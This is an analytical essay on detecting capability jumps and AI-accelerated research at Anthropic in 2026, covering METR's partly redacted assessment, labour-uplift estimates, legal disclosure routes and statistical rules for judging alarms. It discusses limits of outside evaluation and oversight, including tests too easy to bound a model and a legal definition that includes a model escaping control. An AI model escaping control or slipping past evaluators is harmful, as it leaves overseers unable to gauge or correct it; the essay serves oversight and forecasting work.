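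METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR was therefore better able to notice Anthropic misreading a result than running a test badly.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models and internal tests. METR found that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

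That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, such as ones with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the choice of scale matters more here than the noise in the scores.

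When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison and 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its opening summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

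METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, without AI's help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

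### What different outsiders could have concluded

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could defend the much less alarming view that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of later unreleased models make that much harder to believe, because they kept rising at the faster rate.

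Some outsiders could have come closer without inside access. Developers publish a system card with most new models, describing how they tested the model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and of about 1.7 times in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models.

| Outsider | Evidence | Reasonable conclusion in early November 2026 |
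|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from public scores | Released models | A level shift in April, perhaps with no slope change |
| Anyone who read the system cards | Anthropic's own estimates | 1.5 to 1.7 times the old rate |
| Anyone who read METR's assessment | AECI scores that include recent unreleased models | 1.9 times the old rate, and probably a slope change |
| METR | The same scores and the evidence that Anthropic redacted | About twice the old rate, mostly because of AI |

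Inside access changed the estimated rate surprisingly little. The system cards' figure of 1.7 is well within METR's interval, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval around the AECI figure. Access was more useful for learning whether the change was lasting and what had caused it. Public scores could not have shown either for months.

Inside access also let METR date each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, an evaluator can tell a sudden jump from a gradual rise inside the company.

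### A model the public never received

In August, Anthropic disclosed in one of its regular risk reports an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it had made available outside the company, but not as large a jump as Mythos Preview had been.

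The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts it at only 1.5 points on the AECI, or about a month of progress. Anthropic also tested how often its models could find the root cause of problems its researchers had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

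The comparison with Mythos Preview is a little unfair, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. The 12.5-point gap between Model 2 and Mythos 5 is better evidence, and it suggests that a general index can miss progress in the skill that matters most for automated AI research. The public knows about this test only because Anthropic chose to describe it. The report covered events up to 15 July, so it was already a month out of date when it was published.

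### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, telling METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of why one company's research has accelerated would help other companies accelerate theirs.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Its table of missing evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

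Outside readers still can't check the most important conclusions. The published AECI analysis is compatible with a speed-up of only 1.1 times, so a reader who wants to rule that out has to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. The 80% estimate also depends on hidden evidence. So does METR's finding that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

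A second opinion would be especially valuable here because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have settled on 1.4 from the same charts. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

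Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter. Without the check, readers can't tell whether moving computing power from safety research to capability research contributed to the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is some evidence that METR understood what it saw. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let people Anthropic did not choose see the full evidence.

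### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts by treating capability as a product:

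capability = quality of methods × training compute

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates this with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold overall gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If training compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of their usual progress in one year.

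Cotra estimates this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and uses a simple formula from economics:

pace of finding methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

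If computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace of progress and ninefold to triple it, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that labour may now need to rise about tenfold.

A tenfold increase, or uplift, in this sense means that AI helps as much as if each Anthropic researcher had ten working days for every day that passed in the outside world. This would be worth more than having ten times as many employees, because large teams spend time coordinating and often have to wait for one another.

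The result depends heavily on the estimate of overall progress. The table shows the result for several of METR's figures, assuming that methods and training compute normally contribute equally and that AI causes all of the speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
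| 1.9 (main AECI estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

If AI causes only 80% of a doubling, the necessary uplift falls from 9 to about 7. The assumption about experiments matters even more. If labour counted for a third of the research process instead of half, tripling the pace would take a 27-fold uplift. If it counted for two thirds, a roughly fivefold uplift would be enough. No outsider has good data on which share is right. Cotra's arithmetic makes a convincing case that the uplift must be well above two if AI has doubled progress, but the range of 4 to 9 looks more precise than it is.

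### Why labour could give an earlier warning

Benchmark scores are a late sign of automated research. A model's score reflects the work that went into building the model, so any help it gives researchers can only appear in the scores of later models.

Suppose staff get a new internal model in January and it quadruples their research labour. By Cotra's arithmetic, methods would improve twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. An evaluator inside the company could look for the change in labour that month. If the methods found with the model's help go into a successor that finishes training in April, internal scores could start to rise faster then. With a release lag of three months, public scores would follow in July. An increase from 14 to 21 ECI points a year takes about five more months to stand out from an error of three points, so the public might not be confident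 until December.

The change in labour is also larger than the change in scores, so a rough measurement would be enough. Even if the evaluator could only establish that the uplift was between 2 and 8, the implied speed-up would be between 1.2 and 1.9 times.

Unfortunately, developers have mostly measured uplift by asking their staff. In October, Anthropic employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, reporting that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate, but METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is also less impressive because Cotra's figure is itself so uncertain.

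People are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Much better models have since appeared, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys. In the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, wunan includes this objection to an earlier Anthropic survey, in which heavy AI users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The gap between the mean and median also suggests that a few very high answers pulled the mean up considerably.

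Researchers can accurately report how much time AI saved on the work they did and still overstate how much it sped up their research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose a researcher now uses AI to run ten such experiments in one day, which would have taken 15 days without it. The researcher might sincerely report a 15-fold uplift. But without AI they would have run only the two most promising experiments, in three days, and the other eight may have added very little.

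Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a better question to ask about a claimed fourfold uplift. Would the company be indifferent between its current position and one in which technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed? The question covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much in the spring of 2026, when staff were reporting fourfold gains. According to the summary *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain was well below the gain needed to double progress. Cotra's formula supports this argument, since it implies that a fourfold gain makes progress 1.5 times as fast, but that would already have been a large acceleration.

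An evaluator could also use records of work instead of opinions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI performs itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. If AI did half of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, staff would finish it twice as fast, and if AI did 90%, they would finish it ten times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the related point in a model of Anthropic's uplift that faster coding can't raise output beyond a fixed limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck.

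AI's share of the work is still only a rough guide to how much time it saves, because agents may do a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done. The best evidence would come from giving similar research tasks to people with and without the newest model, though a company racing its competitors may not want its researchers to work without it for an experiment.

### From February to November

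Anthropic's disclosures during 2026 show how long outsiders may wait for a clear statement. In February, the company argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, because the staff survey behind the report was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

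METR had access to some non-public material, but it agreed with Anthropic partly because of public evidence. Nobody had reported Claude Opus 4.6, the best model the report covered, automating a major field of research since its release. That kind of evidence isn't available for a model that stays inside the company.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic considers it met under two conditions:

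- it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models;
- automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

The words "or expects" help outsiders because they let the company give a warning before scores confirm it. They also make the threshold depend on internal forecasts, which outsiders can't see.

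In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. The private version, which METR could read, added Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up, which was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was more than twofold.

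METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems fair, since no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

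The public learned this in November. Anthropic first warned, in the securities filing for its planned share sale, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR's two reviews came out on 5 November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

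Anthropic's announcement came 118 days after 15 July. A frontier advancing by 28 ECI points a year would gain about nine points in that time. Inside access informed METR much sooner than it informed the public. METR could read the private wording well before November, but it published its reviews only five days before the announcement.

### Which routes could force a disclosure

None of the main routes to information available in December 2026 would reliably force a developer to tell the public about a capability jump in an unreleased model.

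| Route | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to disclose such a jump | Who would learn, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Voluntary, since October | None in law | Evaluators, perhaps within weeks, then the public after redaction |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Voluntary, agreements announced in November | None in law | Assessors, if it falls within their scope, then the public after redaction and possible delay |
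| American and British government testing | Voluntary | None | Officials, if the developer shares the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Partial, through summaries of risk assessments | State officials, normally within three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Partial, on California's pattern | State officials, within 72 hours for a safety incident |
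| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Little before the model reaches the market | The European Commission, usually around release |
| Whistleblower protection | In force in California and the EU | None, since employees choose whether to report | Authorities, whenever someone comes forward |

Embedded evaluators are the most promising of these for early detection. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. If the redactions are in fact narrow, readers should get more evidence than they did from the November assessment. Permanent evaluators could also notice when employees start using a new model, whereas evaluators who visit for eleven weeks a year would have to reconstruct the other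 41 weeks from records.

OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Assessors examining how OpenAI monitors its agents might not see a jump in mathematical ability. Both companies could also end these arrangements if they became inconvenient.

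Government testers have more authority in principle, but the American framework for testing hacking abilities is voluntary, and Britain's access has depended on American policy. Officials can learn a lot quickly when developers want them to, as they did about the cryptographic weaknesses in December, but a developer that wanted to keep a model secret could decline to submit it.

#### State laws

SB 53 has more force because it applies to models that developers use only internally. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

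The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a serious crime such as a cyberattack, or a model escaping control. A model that only doubled the pace of AI research would not clearly qualify. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, but a sudden rise in capability does not count as such an incident.

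Anthropic's acceleration threshold is part of its voluntary policy, and the company handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A breach of the threshold therefore does not automatically trigger a report to California. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar definition of catastrophic risk for wider regulation. It would cover risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and so would include unreleased models.

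New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Observers will face the same difficulty as under California's law, because a company can have a much better model without having an incident to report.

#### European rules

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and largely exempts research and testing before then. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute. This could reveal a scale-up early, but every frontier model exceeds that threshold, so a notification isn't evidence of a jump.

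The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds a report on each model's risks at about the time of release. It also calls for developers to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk. Those estimates could warn the Commission months ahead, but the public would not normally see them. For a model that stays inside an American company, the European rules probably add very little.

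#### Employees and investors

Employees who have seen an internal model can tell that it is better without a benchmark. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A researcher who reported only a jump in capability, with no clear danger to anyone, would take a bigger legal risk. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but keeping a model internal is not in itself a breach.

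Companies can also order outside reviews of themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an external audit of its risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that the Trust had not demanded one.

Anthropic's clearest public statement about its acceleration appeared in a document it had to file to sell shares. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and people who buy shares can sue if a filing misleads them. This gives a developer a strong reason not to understate a doubling. But the rules protect investors and do not set a deadline for announcing a new capability. A developer that raises its money privately does not have to publish such a filing.

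## How to decide whether a signal is a real jump

Outsiders rarely get conclusive proof of a capability jump. They usually have one or two surprising scores, and their confidence that a jump happened should depend on how common jumps are and how often the test is wrong.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI capability has jumped in the past few months. This roughly matches the data, which show one break in about four years, since a one in four chance each year comes to 10% over about four and a half months. The observer then runs a test that we assume catches 90% of real jumps. The test raises a false alarm 38% of the time, the average in Ho and colleagues' simulations.

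Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 contain a jump, and the test catches 90 of them. The other 900 contain no jump, but the test still raises 342 alarms. So only 90 of the 432 alarms are real:

probability of a jump after one alarm = 90 ÷ (90 + 342) ≈ 21%

A second, independent alarm raises the probability to about 38%, and a third to about 60%. The next table also gives results for the lowest and highest false alarm rates in the simulations.

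| False alarm rate | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 82% | 97% |
| 38% | 21% | 38% | 60% |
| 54% | 16% | 24% | 34% |

At the average rate, the test is more informative when it raises no alarm. The probability of a jump then falls from 10% to about 2%. But this lower probability applies only to models the observer can test, so the absence of an alarm on public models doesn't rule out a jump in an internal model.

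### Alarms with a shared cause

The table assumes that the alarms are independent, meaning that the cause of one false alarm does not make another more likely. Two tests that use the same benchmarks break this assumption. If a developer has trained a model to do well on a famous set of mathematics problems, all the indexes that include those problems will rise together.

Suppose two tests use overlapping benchmarks and the first raises an alarm. The second has a 95% chance of also raising one if the jump is real, and an 80% chance if it isn't. A second alarm then raises the probability of a real jump from 21% to only 24%. A third such test would add even less.

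A signal adds more evidence when its weakness differs from those of the other signals. In July 2026, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and applied several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed, and the assumption is easy to doubt because AI may write longer code for the same job.

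Wordy code could inflate the code figures, but it would not also inflate scores on a mathematics benchmark. If both measures point to an acceleration, an observer can treat them as nearly independent evidence. Anyone could have used both. The code figures alone would not establish that the pace of progress had doubled, because by Cotra's formula, doubling research labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

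### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good case to practise this kind of judgement on. The public could not test it, and Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for it. The main evidence was a chart of AECI scores in the system card that Anthropic published with the announcement.

On that chart, Anthropic's best score rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 161 for Mythos Preview, or 8 points in two months. The earlier rate was about 15.7 points a year, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 8 ÷ 15.7 − 0.17 years, or about four months.

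Anthropic then tested for a slope change by fitting two lines that met at a chosen break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the new rate was 1.86 times the old one. With the break at Opus 4.6, it was 4.28 times. Only the second fit would pass the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used, and it would do so by a wide margin.

Most of this difference comes from dividing a similar surplus by different lengths of time. By a slightly later Anthropic estimate, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year. The next table uses a simpler calculation than Anthropic's to show the new rate for three possible starting dates.

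| When the faster progress began | New rate, in points a year | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before Mythos Preview | 48 | 3.5 |
| Four and a half months before | 29 | 2.2 |
| A year before | 19 | 1.4 |

The score isn't enough to tell which row is right. Anthropic's higher ratio also implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, but the chart shows a gain of 8, probably because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's score. An observer in April should have ignored that ratio because it depended almost entirely on one new model.

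Anthropic checked its result in ways that other observers could copy. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio depended on them. It also refitted the whole scale using only the data available at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It was least sure about the choice of benchmarks. Most were internal, few were hard enough for Mythos Preview, and another reasonable selection could have made the lead larger or smaller.

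Outside researchers had some evidence against another possible explanation, that Anthropic had trained the model for the test. They gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine learning problem, which Anthropic could not have trained it for. That version found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. But this was a single problem, and the researchers warned that its answers were unusually easy to check.

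Two other explanations concerned the cause of the gain. The model's high cost suggested a much larger training run, while Anthropic credited human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from AI, but the company kept the details confidential. Anthropic also reported that when staff looked into several early claims of major contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified.

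Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above the old trend line, within the normal error. This is consistent with Mythos Preview having a one-off lead from a large training run. It is only weak evidence against a slope change, because nine days was far too little time for Mythos Preview to help build the next model. Anthropic's slope calculation also excluded Opus 4.7, because it used only models that set a record.

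A careful reader of the system card could have concluded in April that Anthropic had probably made a real level shift, worth four or five months of progress. A slope change was also possible, but the evidence for it was no stronger.

### Why June was too early

To tell a level shift from a slope change, an observer needed to see what came after Mythos Preview. The next table shows how far above Mythos Preview Anthropic's best model should have been on later dates in each case. It assumes the old rate for a level shift and Anthropic's lower estimate of the new rate, 28.8 points a year, for a slope change.

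| Date | After a level shift | After a slope change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 9 June | 2.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 9 November | 8.0 points | 17.0 points |

In June the gap between the forecasts was less than three points, about the size of the error in one recent score, so even a fair test of Anthropic's best model could easily have given the wrong answer.

Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in late May, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. On 9 June, METR (2026) published the results of a short test of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR called the advance "roughly on-trend" but could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. That description would fit either an ordinary advance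 after a level shift or steady progress along a steeper trend line that already included Mythos Preview.

Public scores made an alarm look even less justified. Claude Fable 5, which came out the same day, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's scale, close to the 162.0 that the trend predicted. It was further ahead of the trend for Anthropic's own public models, which had gained about 13.9 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Fable 5 was 2.8 points above that trend, or about two and a half months ahead, but its uncertainty interval extended down to the trend line.

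In June, someone who followed only the public frontier could reasonably have decided that the April alarm was false, but someone who followed Anthropic should have kept both explanations open. A jump at one developer may not move the public frontier much if a rival already holds the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, had scored 161.7 in April, 1.6 points above the trend.

### The evidence by November

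By November, the two forecasts in the table were nine points apart. The unreleased models' scores in METR's assessment fit a slope change at Anthropic better than a level shift.

METR had also tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the model's strong performance on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR recorded this judgement on 23 September, but the public could not read it until 9 November, 47 days later.

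The faster period in METR's comparison begins in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, so the model was probably a large step within a trend that had already sped up. The earlier start also makes Anthropic's April explanation more believable, since METR thought that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. An observer who announced a slope change in April would have been right, but partly by luck.

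For the industry as a whole, both METR's figures and the public record scores gave weaker support for a slope change.

In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would double overall progress only if the gain its staff reported rose from fourfold to about fortyfold. By October the reported gain was only about twelvefold, but METR thought progress had already doubled. An observer waiting for a fortyfold gain would have missed the change.

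### When tests are too easy or too rare

METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's capability because it had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. It ranks tests on a single scale by how dangerous the abilities they detect are. The evaluator's estimate of a system is the highest level at which the system passes a test.

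Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, *r*, which is high where there are many good tests and zero where there are none. If a system's true level is *y*, the probability that the evaluator's estimate is no higher than *x* is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The integral adds up the testing between the estimate and the truth. The more testing in that range, the less likely the evaluator missed everything in it.

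If the sensitivity *r* is the same everywhere, the estimate is on average 1/*r* too low, and the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e⁻ʳᵈ, where *d* is how far past the threshold the system has gone. The next table applies these formulas to the ECI, with invented sensitivities.

| Sensitivity per ECI point | Average underestimate | Distance past a threshold for a 90% chance of noticing | Delay at 14 points a year | Delay at 28 points a year |
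|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 2.3 points | 2.0 months | 1.0 month |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 4.6 points | 3.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 0.1 | 10 points | 23 points | 19.7 months | 9.9 months |

When AI progress speeds up, an evaluator takes fewer months to notice that a system has crossed a threshold, but the system is just as far past the threshold by then. Bova and colleagues therefore measure the lag in units of AI progress rather than months, which is more useful to someone worried about what a system can do.

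The calculation assumes that evaluators test continuously. If they test once every three months, a system that improves by 28 points a year can gain up to 7 more points before the next round. Monthly testing would reduce that to 2.3 points. But more frequent testing helps little when the tests are too easy, because the system gets a perfect score every round.

A gap in difficulty can even create a false jump. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere except between 160 and 170, where nobody has written any tests. When a system reaches 170, the average estimate is still 158. When it reaches 174, it will probably have passed one of the harder tests, and the average estimate is about 171. Four points of real progress would look like 13. So if evaluators have recently introduced much harder tests, an observer should ask whether older models had a fair chance of getting a middling score on them.

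Bova and colleagues recommend building some tests near the current frontier and some far above it. The nearer ones let evaluators follow steady progress, and the harder ones limit the delay in noticing a very large advance. The researchers also warn that competition between developers can leave too little money for good tests or keep people from acting on the results.

Their model deals only with missed capabilities. It assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can never be too high. In practice, luck or training for the test can make the estimate too high, so an observer also needs a false alarm rate.

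### How informed outsiders have fared

Progress in 2026 surprised many people who follow AI professionally, most of whom had expected it to be slower. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

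In November, METR estimated the newest models' time horizon at about 40 hours. If that is right, the January forecast was too low, though its upper end was quite close, and the March revision was too high. Both conclusions are tentative because horizons this long are hard to measure. Still, Cotra had raised the forecast fourfold partly because of a single, very uncertain estimate.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. Greenblatt could still be right, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, but its central estimate is well above his range.

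Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, publishes regular forecasts, so outsiders can see when its members change their minds. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

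METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration a month before that August update. On 10 November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues called the speed-up "very unexpected", and all of them now thought that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

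Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also found the speed-up much larger than expected. So did METR's own team, according to Mowshowitz. In an informal poll, METR staff did better on a simpler question, whether the time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. The ten or twelve who answered gave this an average probability of 68%.

Forecasters have overestimated progress too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) looks back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour time horizon by August. Greenblatt had found these arguments reasonably compelling, but there was no very large jump, and the horizon's doubling time fell only from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. The low forecast for 2026 may have been partly a reaction to this.

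Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this only about a 6% chance. The deadline has not passed, but in September METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the prediction will probably prove too early. Developers know more than outsiders about their internal models, but this doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters.

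Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have changed their forecasts months before METR's assessment, because the companies had already said how fast they were moving. Mowshowitz also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both points are reasonable, since the companies' claims were evidence even though they had an interest in sounding impressive, and the assessment did not settle what would happen next.

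An observer should be careful about counting all these revisions as separate evidence. Most of these people read the same assessment within two weeks, and several work together or advise one another. If ten forecasters change their minds because of one report, the observer still has only one piece of evidence.

### A procedure for the next alarm

Observers can avoid the worst mistakes if they write down their rule before the next score arrives. The rule should name the index, which models count, the dates where a break may fall, and how large a change must be to raise an alarm. Anthropic tried three break dates for Mythos Preview. If each date had a 38% chance of a false alarm and the three were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. All three used the same scores, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 38%.

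The observer can then apply the rule to past releases, using only the scores that existed on each date, as Anthropic did. This shows how many jumps the rule would have flagged and which ones later evidence supported. A rule that would have flagged a jump at every other release needs a higher threshold.

When a signal suggests a jump, the next step is to list the other possible explanations and decide, before investigating, what observation would count against each.

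| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | New tests bring the score back towards the old line | Anyone who can use the model |
| Training for the test | The gain shrinks on unpublished tasks | Customers and evaluators |
| One larger training run | The model costs more to use, smaller models stay near the old line, and later ones improve at the old rate | Anyone, over several releases |
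| A change in release timing | Internal dates show steady progress | Evaluators with inside access |
| A new training method | Rivals make similar, uneven gains within months | Anyone |
| Automated AI research | Research labour rises first, then several models in a row beat the old trend | Evaluators with inside access, and later the public |

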